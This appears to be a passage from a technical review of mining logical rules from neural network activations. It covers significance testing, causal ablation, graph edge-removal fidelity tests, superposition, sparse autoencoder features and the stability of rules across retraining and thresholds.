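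NeuroLogic needs this check even before it combines any units, because it tries every useful threshold for each unit and class. With 5,000 tweets, 768 units and four classes, this allows about 15 million choices, many more than the number of conjunctions over 20 units.

Chance is nevertheless a poor explanation for the strongest rules. The house rule also holds on 16 graphs of the other class, which gives it a p-value of around 10^-226, and it would remain significant after any plausible correction for multiple testing. The concern about chance applies to the weaker rules that fill up a list of ten, and to small datasets with many columns.

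With large datasets, even useless rules become statistically significant. Suppose a rule's conditions hold on half of 100,000 inputs, and its confidence is 51% when the class makes up 50% of all inputs. Its p-value is about 10^-10, but its lift is only 1.02.

### Active together, or used together

A rule records which units are active when the network gives an output, but some of those units may not contribute to it. Suppose h1 adds 2 to the score of class A, while h2 has an outgoing weight of zero. If the two are always active on the same inputs, the rule "h1 and h2" is exactly as accurate as h1 alone, even though h2 has no effect on the output.

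Changing the units in a rule can show whether the network uses them. A researcher runs the network on an input, sets one unit's output to zero and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the score doesn't change, the network didn't need that unit for that input.

Switching off units one at a time isn't enough to test a conjunction. Suppose h1 and h2 both output 1 on every class A input and 0 on all others. Mining finds the same rule however the next layer combines the two units, but the effect of switching one off on that layer's result depends on how they are combined.

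| How the next layer combines the units | h1 off | h2 off | Both off |
|---|---|---|---|
| It needs both: ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| It adds them: h1 + h2 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Either is enough: h1 + h2 − ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) | 0 | 0 | −1 |

Only the first network computes a conjunction. Switching off one unit at a time can't distinguish the first network from the second, and in the third it would make both units look irrelevant.

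Switching units off tests whether they are necessary for an output, but the rule "if h1 and h2 are active, the output is A" means only that they are sufficient. A more direct test is to take inputs from another class, set the rule's units to values typical of class A, and count how often the output becomes A.

Both tests can mislead. In an ordinary class A input, many other units change along with h1 and h2, so changing only those two may produce a combination that the later layers never received in training. The result can also depend on the replacement value, since setting a unit to its average may have a different effect from setting it to zero. A large enough value in almost any unit with a positive weight can force an output, so the test needs a comparison with other units changed by similar amounts.

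The experiment that supports the ExplaiNN rules by cutting weights in VGG-S comes closest to such a test. Geng and colleagues describe the word masking in NeuroLogic as causal inference, but it tests whether the words affect the units, not whether the units affect the output. The tests of INSIDE-GNN and ActiMine-GNN delete parts of the graph, which changes many units at once.

The best argument for mining rules without causal tests is that many uses need only a reliable association. A rule that predicts when a network will be wrong is a useful warning even if the units in the rule don't cause the mistake. If a solver proves a rule, every input in the range covered that meets the rule's condition will produce the predicted output, although the condition may still include units that have no effect.

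### Deleted parts and unfamiliar graphs

Removal and keep tests have a similar weakness, because a molecule with atoms missing may be unlike anything in the training data. In Raj and Mileo's example, deleting one node from a five-node ring leaves a path, and the network's answer changes from "ring" to "house". The path is neither, but the network can only answer "ring" or "house". The change may show that the network had recognised the ring, or only that it responds unpredictably to paths.

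*What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) lists GInX-Eval, one of several proposed repairs, which retrains the network on graphs with parts removed. Retraining makes such graphs familiar to the network, but the rules describe the network as it was before retraining.

*Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) leaves the network unchanged and alters the input graph less than the ordinary tests do. Its removal test deletes a random share α1 of the mask's edges, and its keep test retains the mask plus a random share α2 of the other edges. The ordinary tests set α1 to 1 and α2 to 0. With a ten-edge mask in a 50-edge graph, setting α1 to 0.2 deletes two edges on average, and setting α2 to 0.8 keeps an average of 32 of the other 40. The score is the average over many random draws. The altered graphs stay closer to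 real ones, but the effects are smaller, and a mask with redundant edges may seem unimportant. A later method, F-Fidelity, adds fine-tuning of the network.

Di Mauro and colleagues show that even deleting an edge can mean two different things. Suppose a node receives messages from three neighbours, each weighted 1/3, and a test deletes two of the edges. One procedure recomputes the weights, so the remaining neighbour gets a weight of 1. The other sets the two deleted messages to zero and leaves the remaining weight at 1/3. If the remaining message is 6, the node receives 6 under the first and 2 under the second.

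On nine datasets, including BA-2Motifs and Mutagenicity, they ranked edges by importance using each procedure, then scored both rankings with both procedures. For networks that simply add up messages, the two procedures gave the same results, as the theory predicts. For graph convolutional and attention networks, the comparison between the rankings depended on the scoring procedure in 10 of 11 cases. In nine of those, each ranking did better under the procedure that had produced it.

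This matters for INSIDE-GNN because that method explains graph convolutional networks. Di Mauro and colleagues also found that, in 7 of the 11 cases, the same GNNExplainer ranking scored differently under the two procedures. They don't consider either procedure the correct one, and recommend that researchers state which they used and also try the other unless the question clearly calls for one. INSIDE-GNN's lead over GNNExplainer on the removal test would be more convincing if it held under both procedures.

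Removal tests can still be useful when they produce graphs unlike those the network was trained on. Random masks of the same size cause much of the same damage, so a mask that changes the output far more often than random ones probably marks something the network uses.

### One unit, several meanings

A layer may need to represent more concepts than it has units. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) describes, for language models, the common hypothesis that each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. When concepts outnumber dimensions, the directions can't all be at right angles, so they overlap. A concept then activates several units, each of which also responds to other concepts.

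One reason to distrust a mined conjunction is that the number of units in it can depend on the choice of axes rather than on the concept. Suppose a layer has two units and represents one concept, which always sets them to 0.6 and 0.8. Mining finds the rule "h1 and h2", which looks like a combination of two concepts. If the axes were rotated to line up with the concept, one unit would have the value 1 and the other 0, and the rule would need only one unit.

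But the axes aren't always arbitrary. ReLU sets negative values to zero in each unit separately, so rotating the axes before that step would change what the network computes. The argument is stronger for the DistilBERT vectors that NeuroLogic uses, because they don't go through such a step at the point where NeuroLogic reads them.

Overlap can also be a reason to mine conjunctions. If four units represent six concepts, with each concept activating a different pair, every unit responds to three concepts and is hard to interpret alone, but each pair identifies exactly one concept. Twenty units have 190 pairs, so they could represent 190 concepts this way. ExplaiNN's prototypes for dog breeds are consistent with this, since groups of units produced recognisable images where single units did not.

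The code gives false conclusions when concepts occur together. Suppose one concept activates h1 and h2, and another activates h3 and h4. When both are present, all four units are active and all six pairs hold, so four of the six conclusions are false. Conjunctions therefore separate meanings well only if few concepts are present at a time.

### Replacing units with learned features

Sparse autoencoders try to recover the concepts themselves. An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. As *Position* (2025) explains, a sparse autoencoder may have more hidden units than inputs, but only a few of them can be active at once. When its input is the activation vector x from another network, it computes

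features = ReLU(W_e (x − b) + c)

and then rebuilds x as W_d × features + b. Training adjusts the weights W_e and W_d and the constants b and c so that the copy is accurate, with a penalty that keeps most features at zero. Each column of W_d is a direction, ideally one that corresponds to a single concept.

A table of these features could replace the activation matrix, with a 1 wherever a feature is above zero. But the penalty interferes with conjunctions. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) explains that if "red" and "triangle" often occur together, the autoencoder can activate fewer features by learning "red triangle" as a single feature. A miner would then find one column instead of a rule. In a related effect called absorption, a general feature stops responding to inputs that a more specific feature covers. For example, a feature for numbers may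 no longer respond to dates, so dates would be missing from the support of any rule that includes it.

A conjunction miner searches for features that occur together, but these are also the hardest for an autoencoder to separate. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) derives a limit on how often features can occur together if its training method is to recover all of them. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), Plascencia trained 200 autoencoders on artificial data with known features, some of which appear only alongside others. None recovered the full set, although they reproduced their inputs almost perfectly. The learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the true ones, and about ten times too many features were active.

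Bolik and colleagues gave language models sentences such as "This is a shovel", added up to five adjectives, and recorded which features were active at the noun. Adding adjectives typically switched off 20% to 60% of the features that were active without them, and more switched off with each adjective. Those features should have remained, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The pattern was similar for models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

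Such losses would be serious for conjunctive rules. If each feature has a 60% chance of staying active, independently of the others, a rule that requires three features still holds only 22% of the time. A relaxed condition like ExplaiNN's, which requires at least two of the three, holds 65% of the time.

The sets still carry some meaning. When Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 text snippets by shared features, many groups had a clear theme, such as political conferences. In artificial data with known features, combining two concepts activated roughly the features of both, as expected, when the autoencoder was wide enough. Neither absorption nor interference between overlapping directions seems strong enough to explain the losses in real models.

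### What thousands of sparse columns cost

Sparse autoencoders often have tens of thousands of features, which greatly increases the number of possible conjunctions. But if few features are active on each input, most of those conjunctions never occur. The table compares a layer of 4,096 units, half of them active on each input, with an autoencoder of 32,768 features, 50 of them active on each input, using 100,000 inputs for both.

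| | 4,096 units | 32,768 features |
|---|---|---|
| Possible triples | 1.1 × 10^10 | 5.9 × 10^12 |
| Triples active on one input | 1.4 billion | 19,600 |
| Inputs that activate an average column | 50,000 | 153 |
| Inputs that activate two unrelated columns | 25,000 | 0.2 |

With the autoencoder, testing every possible triple takes about 500 times as much work, but listing only the triples present on each input takes about 70,000 times less. Recording the active features also takes less storage, with five million entries instead of 205 million.

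Sparsity also makes a minimum support threshold more effective. Two unrelated features are active together on 0.2 inputs on average, so requiring at least 20 shared inputs removes nearly all chance pairs. Tarone's method can leave such pairs out of the number of tests it corrects for, while a Bonferroni correction over all triples would require p-values below 10^-14.

The savings depend on the features being sparse. Plascencia found a tenfold excess of active features in artificial data. With that excess, 500 features would be active per input instead of 50, and each input would contain 20.7 million triples, about 1,000 times as many. Long conjunctions remain a problem even with 50 active features, because one input satisfies 2^50 conjunctions, or about 10^15. Closed sets would merge many of these only if the same features kept occurring together.

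### Retraining and different thresholds

A rule about how networks learn a task should reappear when someone trains the network again. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 7 in one network need not correspond to unit 7 in another. A researcher therefore has to compare the inputs on which the rules hold, or the subgraphs that describe them.

Geng and colleagues compared LogicXGNN's subgraphs across three random seeds. They divided the number of subgraphs found in all three runs by the largest number found in any one run. LogicXGNN scored 67% on Mutagenicity and 60% on BBBP, compared with 38% and 20% for GraphTrail. These figures are for explanations with five or six predicates per class. With three per class, LogicXGNN's subgraphs were almost perfectly stable, so the main patterns recur more reliably than the details. Geng and colleagues interpret the result as robustness to randomness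 in training and sampling. If the seeds changed only the explanation procedure, the result would be much weaker evidence that the subgraphs recur when the network is retrained.

The NeuroLogic experiments on small datasets retrained the network with five different data splits and initialisations. The number of conjunctions for tumour type averaged 3.6 and varied by 1.6 from run to run, while the telescope data always gave six. These counts don't show whether the runs found the same conjunctions.

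Learned features also vary. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) trained autoencoders with 32,768 features on the same layer of a small language model, changing only the random seed. Even across nine of them, about 35% of the features appeared in only one. If a rule used three features picked at random, the chance that all three also appeared in other autoencoders would be about 27%.

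There is less evidence on activation thresholds, because INSIDE-GNN always uses zero and the ActiMine-GNN paper reports no results for other thresholds. But the INSIDE-GNN paper prints the activation values for its four-graph example, which show how much the choice could matter. At a threshold of zero, the rule for units 1 and 6 separates the classes perfectly, while the rule for units 3 and 5 holds in all four graphs. Raising the threshold to 0.15 removes one class 1 graph from the first rule and one class 0 graph from the second. The first rule's weighted relative accuracy falls from 0.25, the best in the example, to 0.125, and the second's rises from 0 to 0.125, so the two rules tie.
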